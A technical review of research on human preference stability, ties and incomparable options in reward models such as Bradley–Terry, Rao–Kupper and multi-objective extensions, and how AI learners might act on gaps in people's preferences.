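In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, and in the larger of the two studies they appeared twice per session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. The larger study recruited 82 people, and the results cover the 52 who answered at least 300 questions.

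Three of the repeated questions were easy, and people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three that divided people, they gave their usual answer between 86% and 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

These percentages make people look more consistent than they are, because the "usual" answer is whichever one a person gave more often. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would still score about 59% on average. We can estimate from the averages and the spread between people that two randomly chosen answers by the same person to the same divisive question would differ about a fifth of the time. Still, people's answers were far from random. On one question, answers split 53% to 47% between the two patients, yet individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time, so most of them evidently leaned one way.

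Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that people changed their answers because they were rushing. On the same question, people took an average of 13.7 seconds to give an unusual answer and 9.1 seconds to give a usual one. Misclicks probably didn't cause the changes either, because people took back fewer than 2% of their choices when a pop-up asked them to confirm. The number of differences between the patients also explained little, since the patients in one of the easy questions differed in all five features, just as they did in the divisive ones.

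The best predictor of consistency was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and used it to score the patients. On the divisive questions, people were more consistent when the two scores were further apart (r = 0.43). Part of this correlation is built in, because the answers to the repeated questions also helped determine the scores. If someone splits their answers evenly between two patients, the model will tend to give those patients similar scores.

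Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem by estimating each person's weights only from questions that weren't repeated. They followed 404 people through three to five sessions, about two days apart. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. People departed from it more often when the patients' scores were close, when their choices depended on many features, and when they took longer to decide.

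So people change their answers more often when the decision is close. But as with the reversed rankings of gambles, either random error or gaps in preference could explain this. Neither study tested which explanation was right by slightly improving one patient's profile.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes of mind. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and measured how often that person's models agreed about new pairs of patients. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (ρ = −0.12). They then divided people into four groups according to whether their answers and their models were each more or less stable than the median.

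| Answers | Models | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | stable | 147 | they relied more on their most important feature |
| stable | unstable | 49 | the same, but they used more features to begin with |
| unstable | stable | 55 | little, and they kept using many features |
| unstable | unstable | 153 | the weights they gave to many features |

Each model rests on only 60 answers, so inconsistent answers alone could have given people in the last group different models, even if their values never changed. People in the first two groups may have relied more on one feature because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they were tired. The extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that these two groups also said they had considered more features than their choices revealed. Their answers may have been stable partly because they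 took a shortcut.

Both designs repeated questions within and between sessions, which could help identify changes of mind, but the main stability figures pool the two. Interviews show changes of mind more clearly. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants, when asked for their reasons, changed their view on whether a patient's dependents should matter. A third came to treat expected working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. A learner should follow changes like these, because averaging the earlier and later answers would misrepresent what these people now think.

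Unstable answers also make people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on each person's answers and tested it on other answers from the same person. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group with unstable answers and models than for the group with stable ones. For the unstable group, models trained on a single session usually became less accurate over time.

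### Judgements of AI-written replies

Developers rarely show an annotator the same pair of replies twice, so there is less evidence about how often annotators agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), one of the most recent studies to measure this, people compared replies written with and without access to their personal history. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again, covering 75 comparisons in which they had originally preferred one reply.

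| First answer | Preferred the same reply again |
|---|---|
| "much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a disagreement. In the full study, about 18% of judgements were "about the same", so someone answering at random in those proportions would have repeated their preference about 41% of the time. This makes 59% less alarming than it would be if people had only two options. The sample is too small to show that strong preferences are more stable than weak ones, though it would be surprising if they weren't.

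Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. But PRISM's participants scored opening replies alongside replies from other models, so this reply may have been compared with better ones on some occasions than on others, as in Hsee's experiment.

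In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another such request.

Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM by cause, attributing 25 to having no opinion and 14 to constructed preferences. These labels depend heavily on the content of the exchange, with greetings going into the first category and controversial topics mostly into the second. The labels are therefore an interpretation of the changed scores, not independent evidence of their cause.

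Inconsistency can still affect what a model learns. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. The scale may explain part of the difference, because annotators who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to vary. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore also remove more permissive ones.

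People can judge AI outputs fairly consistently on questions other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two outputs were, then rated the same pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. If the ratings were whole numbers, at least two-thirds of them didn't change.

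### Training people to fit the learner's model

If people's answers depend on how they approach a question, developers could train them to approach it in the way the learner assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple driving game. Participants first learned the scoring rules, such as losing 1 point for each move, gaining 1 for each coin and gaining 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of short routes that began in the same place.

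A learner could assume that people judge a route by its *partial return*, meaning the points earned so far. Or it could assume that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the route falls short of the best possible play. For routes with the same starting point in a game without chance, the one with less regret is the one with the higher possible final score. Suppose that two routes each take three moves. The first collects two coins but ends seven moves from the destination, while the second collects none and ends three moves away. If there are no other coins to collect, the scores are:

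| Route | Points so far | Most points still available | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 43 | 42 |
| Second | −3 | 47 | 44 |

The first route has the higher partial return and the second has less regret, so a preference for the second would mislead a learner that assumes people compare routes by partial return.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. They displayed the relevant number beside each route, trained people to calculate and use it, or changed only the question. The new question replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage answers based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage answers based on regret. The table shows the share of answers that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the intervention group.

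| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training in the same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the number had a large effect, but the developer must already know the person's values to do this. Training also worked well, except when people learned to calculate regret in one game and then had to apply it in another, which they found tiring. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. Apart from the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treated their hundreds of answers as independent, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

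Answers that fit the assumed rule more closely didn't always help the learner. People trained in partial return gave answers that matched that rule better than the control group's did. But a learner that assumed partial return was worse at finding scoring rules that led to good driving when it used the trained group's answers instead of the control group's. In most of the other comparisons, the intervention improved the scoring rules the learner recovered.

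Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. In the game, they could check the learned scoring rule against the one they had taught, but a developer who wants to learn someone's own values has no known rule to check against.

Two of their results suggest that training can override people's judgement. People trained in partial return followed the rule in 76% of their answers, but when asked how often they agreed with it, they gave an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average for regret was 6.3. Training also made the answer "can't tell" less common. The control group gave it 27 times in 500 comparisons, people trained in partial return gave it 3 times, and those trained in regret gave it 9 times.

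Training people to judge replies is a problem for value learning when it settles a trade-off that they haven't settled themselves. In the candour example, a developer could train the person to give candour and kindness equal weight. The person would then choose A+ over B every time, and the data wouldn't show the gap in their preferences. Asking the person to judge candour alone is less troubling, because it makes the covering consideration explicit and still lets the person decide which reply is more candid.

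## How can a learner represent options that cannot be compared, and act on them?

Forcing people to choose between two options hides gaps in their preferences, so developers could allow other answers. The most common addition is "about the same". Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow this answer more than fifty years ago. But a learner that confuses ties with gaps will act on preferences the person doesn't have.

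### Models with ties

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the two standard extensions side by side. Let Δ = r(x) − r(y) be the difference between two scores. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967,

P(x wins) = σ(Δ − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(Δ − log θ) − σ(−Δ − log θ)

and in the Davidson model of 1970,

P(x wins) = e^(Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

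θ and ν control how common ties are. If θ = 1 or ν = 0, ties never occur and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains where the formulas come from. Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't perceive small differences, so a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold, log θ. Davidson wanted to keep the Bradley–Terry ratio of wins to losses, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning.

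With θ = 3 and ν = 2, two replies with equal scores tie half the time in both models:

| Score difference | x wins (Rao–Kupper) | Tie (Rao–Kupper) | x wins (Davidson) | Tie (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 67% | 30% |

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that the models also make different predictions about the answers that aren't ties. When x scores 1 point higher, it wins 73% of those answers in Davidson's model, exactly as in Bradley–Terry, but 81% in Rao and Kupper's.

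### Training with ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analysed what happens when people must name a winner even for pairs they see as tied. They assumed people follow the Rao–Kupper model and toss a coin when they see a tie. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these answers then underestimates every score difference. With the Rao–Kupper tie parameter θ set to 3, a true difference of 1 shrinks to 0.77 and a true difference of 3 shrinks to 2.54. The error never exceeds log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.51 here, and it never changes which reply scores higher, so forcing people to break real ties does limited damage.

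Liu and colleagues had no human data with ties, so they used two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to identify pairs of equally good replies in a public dataset. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. They then trained a small language model on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, with and without the tie formula. The model that hadn't supplied the labels judged the results. The version with the tie formula did better as the share of ties rose, and clearly won when every training pair was a tie. The advantage was smaller with Qwen2's labels, perhaps because Qwen2 labelled too many pairs as ties. Because the full dataset had so few ties, Liu and colleagues expected the formula to make little difference there.

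They also corrected for hidden ties in the original forced answers. The corrected model won 56% of decisive comparisons against the uncorrected one with Llama 3 as the judge, and 54% with Qwen2.

Developers often discard pairs of outputs when it is hard to tell which is better. Chen and colleagues tested whether such pairs could be useful in translation and summarisation. They selected pairs that an automatic measure or an earlier model had scored almost equally, rather than asking people to identify ties. Results got worse when they added these pairs to ordinary direct preference optimisation with the slightly better output as the winner, but not when they added them as ties to a version based on either formula. Adding them as ties also kept the trained model closer to the original.

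*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses human answers on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The method learns thresholds that divide the difference between two replies' scores into seven bands. With three bands and symmetric thresholds, it would be the Rao–Kupper model. The symmetric version had the highest average score in 7 of 12 comparisons with other ways of using graded answers. But Afsharrad and colleagues define the middle answer as covering both people who find two replies about equal and people who are unsure which is better, so the method can't distinguish a tie from a gap in preferences.

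Chatbot arenas, where users compare replies from two anonymous models, also give reason for caution in interpreting "about the same" judgments. Between 30% and 40% of these comparisons end in a draw, after which rating systems usually move the two models' ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions of later results 0.5% to 3% more accurate, even though those results included draws. Closely rated models were hardly more likely to draw than other pairs. Draws were about 35% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy or highly objective.

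A draw is therefore weak evidence about whether two models are equally capable, though the two replies may still be equally good. The results also suggest that many draws don't mark replies that users couldn't compare. The most subjective questions produced fewer draws, even though we would expect values to conflict more often on those questions. Users may just pick one reply when they can't compare the two.

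Real ties matter for reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, includes questions with several correct answers. To do well on them, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the margin between the two groups must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. This test is sensible when the correct answers really are equally good.

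### Why a tie is the wrong label for a gap

If the person in the candour example could answer "about the same", they would probably give that answer for A and B, because they prefer neither. A reward model trained on this answer gives the two replies similar scores. It will then rank A+ above B if the developer improved A, or B+ above A if the developer improved B, although the person has neither preference. A small edit, such as a clearer sentence, would determine whether the person gets a blunt reply or a gentle one.

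Including both improved replies shows that no choice of scores can fix this. The person prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and answers "about the same" for the other four pairs. If all six questions are equally common, the best fit gives A and B the same score, and gives A+ and B+ the same higher score. The score difference is then the same for "A+ or A?" and "A+ or B?", so the model must predict the same answers to both. But the person always chooses A+ over A and never says that A+ is better than B. Even with unlimited data and the best value of θ or ν, both tie models would predict "A+ is better" only about half the time for each question.

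### Incomparability as a separate answer

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or the two are incomparable. Their options are sequences of actions, such as two ways of driving that trade speed against safety, but the same model could apply to replies. They note that people may call options incomparable because the question is unclear, because information is missing, or because their objectives conflict. The model covers only the last case.

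Each option gets several scores, one for each objective, and the model turns the differences between two options' scores into a probability for each answer. Drago and colleagues set three conditions:

- If one option is far ahead on every objective, the most likely answer is that it is better.
- If the options are level on every objective, the most likely answer is "equally good".
- If each option is far ahead on at least one objective, the most likely answer is "incomparable".

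These conditions make training harder. The Bradley–Terry loss is *convex* in the score difference, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl, so a procedure that keeps moving downhill won't get stuck above the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the three conditions has a loss that is convex in the score differences for all four answers.

Suppose one reply is far more candid than another but far less kind, and both differences are gradually reversed. "Incomparable" must be the most likely answer at both ends, but not in the middle, where the replies are equally candid and equally kind. The loss for that answer will therefore usually be low at the ends and higher in between, which is impossible for a convex, or bowl-shaped, function.

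The only way to avoid the hump is to give "incomparable" the same probability, p, all the way along, but this doesn't work either. For the other losses to be convex, the probability of "equally good" must fall to zero at both ends, leaving a single other answer at each end with probability 1 − p. "Incomparable" has to be more likely than that answer, so p must be above one half. But in the middle, "equally good" has to be more likely than "incomparable", and two answers can't both have a probability above one half.

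Drago and colleagues therefore accept a loss that isn't convex. Their model, *multi-objective Bradley–Terry*, gives each answer a strength. For two objectives on which the options differ by D₁ and D₂, the strengths are:

| Answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| The first is better | (D₁ + D₂) / 2 |
| The second is better | −(D₁ + D₂) / 2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ × \|D₁ − D₂\| / √2 + β |

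The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its strength. The parameters α and β reflect how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable, and γ is their sensitivity to conflict. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, this is Davidson's model. Removing ties as well gives the Bradley–Terry model.

When β is zero, γ corresponds to a range of acceptable weights. "The first is better" is more likely than "incomparable" exactly when the first option scores higher at every weight within γ/√2 of one half. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 in the candour example therefore corresponds to a γ of about 0.28. The table below uses this value, with α = 0.5 and objective scores four times the candour and kindness scores. Reply D scored (3, 4), and the person likes it less than A.

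| Question | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ or A? | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| A or B? | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
| A+ or B? | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
| A or D? | 96% | under 1% | under 1% | 4% |

Unlike the tie models, this one can predict that A+ is better than A but not better than B. It can also predict a clear preference for A over D, even though D is kinder.

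### What the learner can no longer guarantee

Because the loss isn't convex, training may stop at a fit that isn't the best one. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error, but part of the bound is proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable" and doesn't shrink as the data grow. For two objectives, they can find the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they don't know of an efficient method for three.

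The answers also reveal less about each score than they would in a Bradley–Terry model, where they determine the scores up to an added constant. With two objectives, the answers don't show which score is candour and which is kindness. They also can't distinguish someone with a large conflict between the objectives and a low γ from someone with a smaller conflict and a higher γ. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of scores can fit the answers equally well. Only the total across the objectives can always be recovered.

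This affects what a system can safely do with the scores. With two objectives, behaviour that maximises a positively weighted sum of the scores will be *Pareto optimal* by the person's true scores, meaning that no other behaviour would be better on one objective without being worse on another. With three objectives, this is certain only if the weights are fairly close to equal, and otherwise it is only approximately true. Drago and colleagues say that their identifiability results become vacuous above three objectives.

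These guarantees assume that the model is right and that the learner has found scores that predict the person's answers exactly. The developer also has to know the number of objectives in advance. Drago and colleagues illustrate the model in a simulated grid world, not with human answers, so we don't yet know how well it describes people. (Other experiments, covered next, test whether letting people report indecision helps a learner.)

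### Choosing among undominated options

A learner that has represented options as incomparable still has to decide what to do. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the usual methods for pursuing several objectives don't detect incomparability. One method combines the objectives into a weighted sum. Planning software for autonomous cars does this with safety, comfort and progress, using weights that engineers set through test scenarios. A weighted sum, like a single reward score, cannot represent incomparability.

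The other method is to list all the Pareto optimal options, but this list doesn't show which choices are hard. Wang points out that two options can both be on it even when one is clearly better, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Two options can also both be on it when the person is indifferent between them. For example, someone may consider three apples and four oranges exactly as good as one apple and seven oranges.

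Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers can't find any options incommensurable. This is true of a system that knows only how each option scores on each objective, but a learner that also knows which weights the person accepts can identify incommensurable options. Replies A and D are both Pareto optimal if they are the only two available, but A is better at every accepted weight, from 0.3 to 0.7. A and B are incommensurable because which one is better depends on the weight. Two equally good replies would tie at every weight.

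Such a learner can start by removing the dominated options. If A, A+, B and D are available, this leaves A+ and B. It could then pick between them arbitrarily, for example by taking the first on the list. Wang thinks this is appropriate for a decision like choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. But a tiebreaker that a system applies thousands of times becomes a policy. If the tiebreaker always favours the gentle reply, someone with no preference between blunt and gentle replies will never get a blunt one.

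Randomising avoids this but makes the system less predictable. A writer who submits two similar stories might get harsh criticism of one and vague praise for the other. A random choice also seems wrong in some serious cases. Wang discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Tossing a coin would not have been a proper way to settle the matter.

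Asking the person makes more sense when a lot is at stake and there is time. Benavoli and colleagues found that recording the gap also removes an assistant's reason to avoid asking. But repeating "which is better?" only produces another forced answer, so the assistant could instead show the person A+ and B and explain what they would give up by choosing each.

Wang describes a similar approach to allocating donated livers. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies and plotted how each traded off deaths, transport distance and differences in access between regions. They then left the choice to policymakers. This wouldn't work for every decision. For example, passengers can't choose each time a self-driving car adjusts its path.

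The person may also be able to fill the gap by making a commitment, as Chang suggests. Wang agrees that deliberation can create a preference without any new facts. Suppose the person in the candour example thinks about what kind of critic they want to be and decides to put candour first. If they now accept only weights from 0.55 to 0.7, they prefer A to B, because even at 0.55, A scores 5.75 and B scores 5.25. The learner should record this as a change in the person's preferences, not as an existing preference it had failed to detect.

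The learner shouldn't make the commitment on the person's behalf. Wang doubts that AI agents could resolve hard choices by making such commitments, since they would need the autonomy to modify their own objectives. Wang also finds it unclear whether giving them that autonomy would be a good idea. The more basic problem for value learning is that a weight the learner chose for itself is not evidence of what the person values.

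### Can successive trades exploit a gap?

All these rules leave some pairs of options unranked, at least for a while. Some people think a capable agent would want to rank them, because otherwise a series of trades could leave it worse off than it needed to be.

Suppose an assistant acting on the person's preferences has written A. It can swap A for B and then B for A+, but it cannot swap A directly for A+. As the weight on candour rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the value of A rises from 4.5 to 6.5 and the value of A+ from 5 to 7, while the value of B falls from 6.5 to 4.5.

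If the assistant swaps only when the new reply is better at every acceptable weight, it will refuse to swap A for B, because B is worse at 0.7. It therefore keeps A, although it could have had A+, which is better at both ends of the weight range.

John Wentworth once argued that there was nothing wrong with an agent like this, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains why he changed his mind. In its example, two people share a pizza and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about where anchovy ranks. One vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. They could do better by agreeing in advance that each will sometimes give up a veto.

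The two ends of the range of weights can take the place of the two people. Suppose the assistant starts with A in half of cases and B in the other half. With both vetoes in force, it finishes with the same split. Now suppose it commits to always swapping A for B, and to swapping B for A+ with a probability of one half. After the first swap it always has B, and after the second it has B half the time and A+ half the time. B is as common as before, but the other half of cases now end with A+ instead of A.

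Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these has a reason to complete its preferences, and that the process stops only when the agent is maximising a single utility function. They call their argument a sketch and acknowledge several problems, including that their agents ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make the agreement.

The argument was partly a response to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had suggested using gaps in preferences to design AI systems that humans can shut down. Thornley replied that the argument depends on one trading rule, the veto, and that an agent can avoid the problem by looking ahead. From A, the assistant can finish with A, B or A+. The person prefers A+ to A, so the assistant should rule out keeping A and swap it for B. It can then keep B or swap again for A+. It never finishes with a reply worse than another it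 could have had, and it never has to decide whether A+ is better than B.

Wentworth objected that agents often don't know which trades they will be able to make. But the assistant can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. If it has a 50% chance of being able to swap B for A+, then swapping A for B gives it an even chance of ending up with A+ or B. This gamble is worth 5.75 at both ends of the range of weights, while A is worth less than that at 0.3 and more at 0.7. The person therefore has no preference between A and the gamble, and keeping A isn't a mistake. If the chance of the second swap is above 80%, the gamble is better than A at every acceptable weight, and the assistant should take it.

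One of Thornley's critics thought that keeping A would be a mistake even at 50%, because giving up A leaves the assistant better off if the offer comes and leaves it with B, which is not worse than A, if the offer doesn't come. But when two options are incomparable, "not worse" doesn't mean "at least as good". Someone whose weight turned out to be 0.7 would lose two points by ending up with B instead of A.

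Thornley accepts that completing the preferences could help when a designer can look ahead but the agent they are building can't. Even then, the benefit depends on which trades are likely. Suppose half the time choosing B leads to an offer of A+, and the other half choosing A leads to an offer of B+. An agent that can't tell which case it is in will miss an improvement half the time, whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or picks at random. If some trades are much more common than others, a developer might still complete the preferences of a system that handles each request separately. The completed ranking would then reflect the trades the developer expected as well as what the person wanted.

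An assistant that revises a reply several times faces the opposite risk. If it accepts any change that doesn't make the reply worse by the person's preferences, it could replace A with B, and then B with A−, the slightly worse version of A. The person has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, but they prefer A to A−. The assistant can avoid this without knowing exactly how much candour is worth, by keeping a record of its earlier drafts and never replacing the current one with anything worse than a draft it has given up.

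## Does letting people report indecision recover their values better?

A learner can treat options as incomparable only if people's answers show which ones they can't compare. The simplest way to find out is to let people say that they can't decide. Many people choose this answer when it is offered, but often for reasons other than a gap in their preferences. Simulations suggest that a learner can use these answers to find people's values with far fewer questions, though the simulated people report their indecision more reliably than real people would.

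### Who should get the kidney?

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between two fictional kidney patients, as in the studies of repeated moral choices. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group had to name a patient, while the other could also answer "flip a coin".

In the first study, 62 people with the coin option and 60 without it answered the same 15 questions. Those with the option flipped the coin in 275 of their 930 answers (30%). Dropping these answers, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, did not give the same result as the group without the coin option. Either method should have done so if people flipped the coin only when the patients seemed about equally deserving.

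| Group and method | Votes for the less popular patient |
|---|---|
| No coin option | 17% |
| Coin option, dropping the flips | 11% |
| Coin option, counting each flip as two half votes | 23% |

The forced group's figure falls between the other two, which suggests that many people flip a coin even though they lean towards one patient. If the option to flip didn't change any other answers, about 71% of the flips would have been votes for the more popular patient in a forced choice.

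On one question, 35 of 62 people flipped the coin, yet 54 of the 60 people in the forced group chose the same patient. McElfresh and colleagues list the counts for all 15 questions. One question's count appears to be a misprint. Across the other 14, people were no more likely to flip the coin when the forced group was closely divided (r = −0.16).

Fairness may explain some of this. McElfresh and colleagues report that when two patients differ only by one drink a week, people overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker if they have to choose, but most would rather flip a coin. They may think the difference matters but is too small to decide who gets a kidney. Someone who thinks this prefers a lottery to either patient, so there is no gap in their preferences. Others may flip the coin to avoid responsibility for a painful decision. "Flip a coin" is a poor substitute for "I can't decide" because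 it adds a third option that people can want for its own sake.

### Why people flip the coin

In the second study, 132 people in each group judged 40 randomly generated pairs. Of those with the coin option, 26 never used it. For the other 106, McElfresh and colleagues compared models based on different theories of indecision. Each model gives every allowed answer a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. In the table, u(x) is the value the person places on patient x, and λ is a threshold that differs from person to person.

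| The person flips when... | Score for choosing x over y | Score for flipping | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patients are close in value | u(x) − u(y) | λ | 29 |
| the patients are far apart in value | u(x) − u(y) | 2\|u(x) − u(y)\| − λ | 11 |
| both patients have a low value | u(x) | λ | 8 |
| both patients have a high value | u(x) | 2 × the lower value − λ | 22 |
| neither patient is better on every feature | x's smallest advantage on any feature | λ | 0 |

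A small neural network best fitted the answers of 30 of the remaining 36 people, a standard logit model those of 5, and random answering those of 1. The neural network's success is misleading because it matched the 20 answers it trained on almost perfectly but, for the typical person, predicted the other 20 slightly worse than random guessing.

No single explanation fits everyone, and the data don't distinguish well between the explanations. For the typical person, the first model assigned the actual answers a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for the standard logit model and 33% for guessing among three answers. The second model is also psychologically implausible, since it assumes that people flip a coin when one patient is much better. McElfresh and colleagues included it only for completeness and were surprised that it fitted anyone.

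The last model is the closest to a real gap in preference, and it wasn't the best fit for anyone. But it is an extreme version of the idea, because a large advantage on one feature can never make up for a disadvantage on another. The model is based only on a patient's worst feature. In the candour example, this would be like accepting any weight from 0 to 1. One patient was at least as good as the other on all three features in only about 41% of the random pairs, so someone who followed this rule strictly would flip the coin for the other 59%. McElfresh and colleagues didn't test a model with a limited range of weights, such as 0.3 to 0.7.

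The study doesn't show that the coin option gave a better picture of people's values. The estimated weights were similar in both groups, which favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents. Even if the weights had differed, the study had no independent record of anyone's values to check them against.

### Conflict and indifference as hidden states

In a simulation, researchers choose the true values, so they can check whether a learner recovers them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, use this approach to study how one person wants an automated system to make decisions. They model the person as having several *priorities*, such as saving as many people as possible or protecting family members. A *decision rule* specifies what to do in every possible case, and each priority ranks all the possible rules. The priorities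 have weights that add up to 1.

When the person compares x and y in a particular case, the model adds up the evidence for each side separately:

s₊ = the sum of weight × advantage over the priorities that favour x

s₋ = the sum of weight × advantage over the priorities that favour y

Two thresholds, τ_r and τ_κ, then determine the person's hidden state:

- If s₊ + s₋ is below τ_r, the person is indifferent.
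- If s₊ + s₋ is at least τ_r but the difference between s₊ and s₋ is less than τ_κ × (s₊ + s₋), the person is conflicted.
- Otherwise, the person prefers the side with more evidence.

A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between s₊ and s₋, which is zero both when nothing is at stake and when two strong considerations cancel out. It is the special case in which both thresholds are zero, the noise is logistic, and each priority's evaluation of one case doesn't depend on what happens in the others.

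The two replies to the writer fit this model if candour and kindness are the priorities, each is weighted one half, and the scores run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10. The table uses thresholds τ_r = 0.04 and τ_κ = 0.4.

| Question | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.25 | 0.25 | conflict |
| A+ or B? | 0.275 | 0.225 | conflict |
| A+ or A? | 0.05 | 0 | prefers A+ |
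| A or D? | 0.25 | 0.05 | prefers A |

A conflict threshold of 0.4 means the evidence for one side must outweigh the evidence for the other by at least 7 to 3. Someone who accepts any weight on candour from 0.3 to 0.7 has the same requirement, so the model can represent the person in the candour example.

Indifference has a looser meaning here than in the rest of this report. In this model, a person is indifferent when too little is at stake to produce a preference, so a small improvement to one option may not end the indifference. If τ_r were 0.4, this person would count as indifferent between A+ and A, and even between A and D, because the total evidence in both cases is below 0.4.

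Flanigan and Si also looked for signs of indecision in real people. They went back to the transcripts of 20 interviews about kidney allocation, each covering three comparisons, and marked hedging, self-correction, weighing both sides at length, discomfort, and statements that the choice was hard. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one of these signs, and 8 did so on at least two of the three comparisons. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But the criteria were broad, because even "probably" or "I guess" could count as hedging, and people also hedge about choices they are able to make.

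### Priorities that disappear from single cases

Some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si show with a very small example that comparing one case at a time can miss these priorities completely.

Suppose a system has two equally valuable goods to give out, and each must go to either Ann or Bob. The person cares mostly about equality (weight 0.9) and a little about family (weight 0.1), and Ann is a relative.

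| Rule | Equality | Family | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to Ann | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both to Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner asks who should get the first good without mentioning the second. Equality favours Ann if Bob is getting the second good, and favours Bob by the same amount if Ann is getting it. These effects cancel out, leaving family as the only consideration, so the person leans towards Ann. The same thing happens when the learner asks about the second good, and the learner concludes that Ann should get both. This rule is worth 0.10 to the person, whereas one good each would have been worth 0.95.

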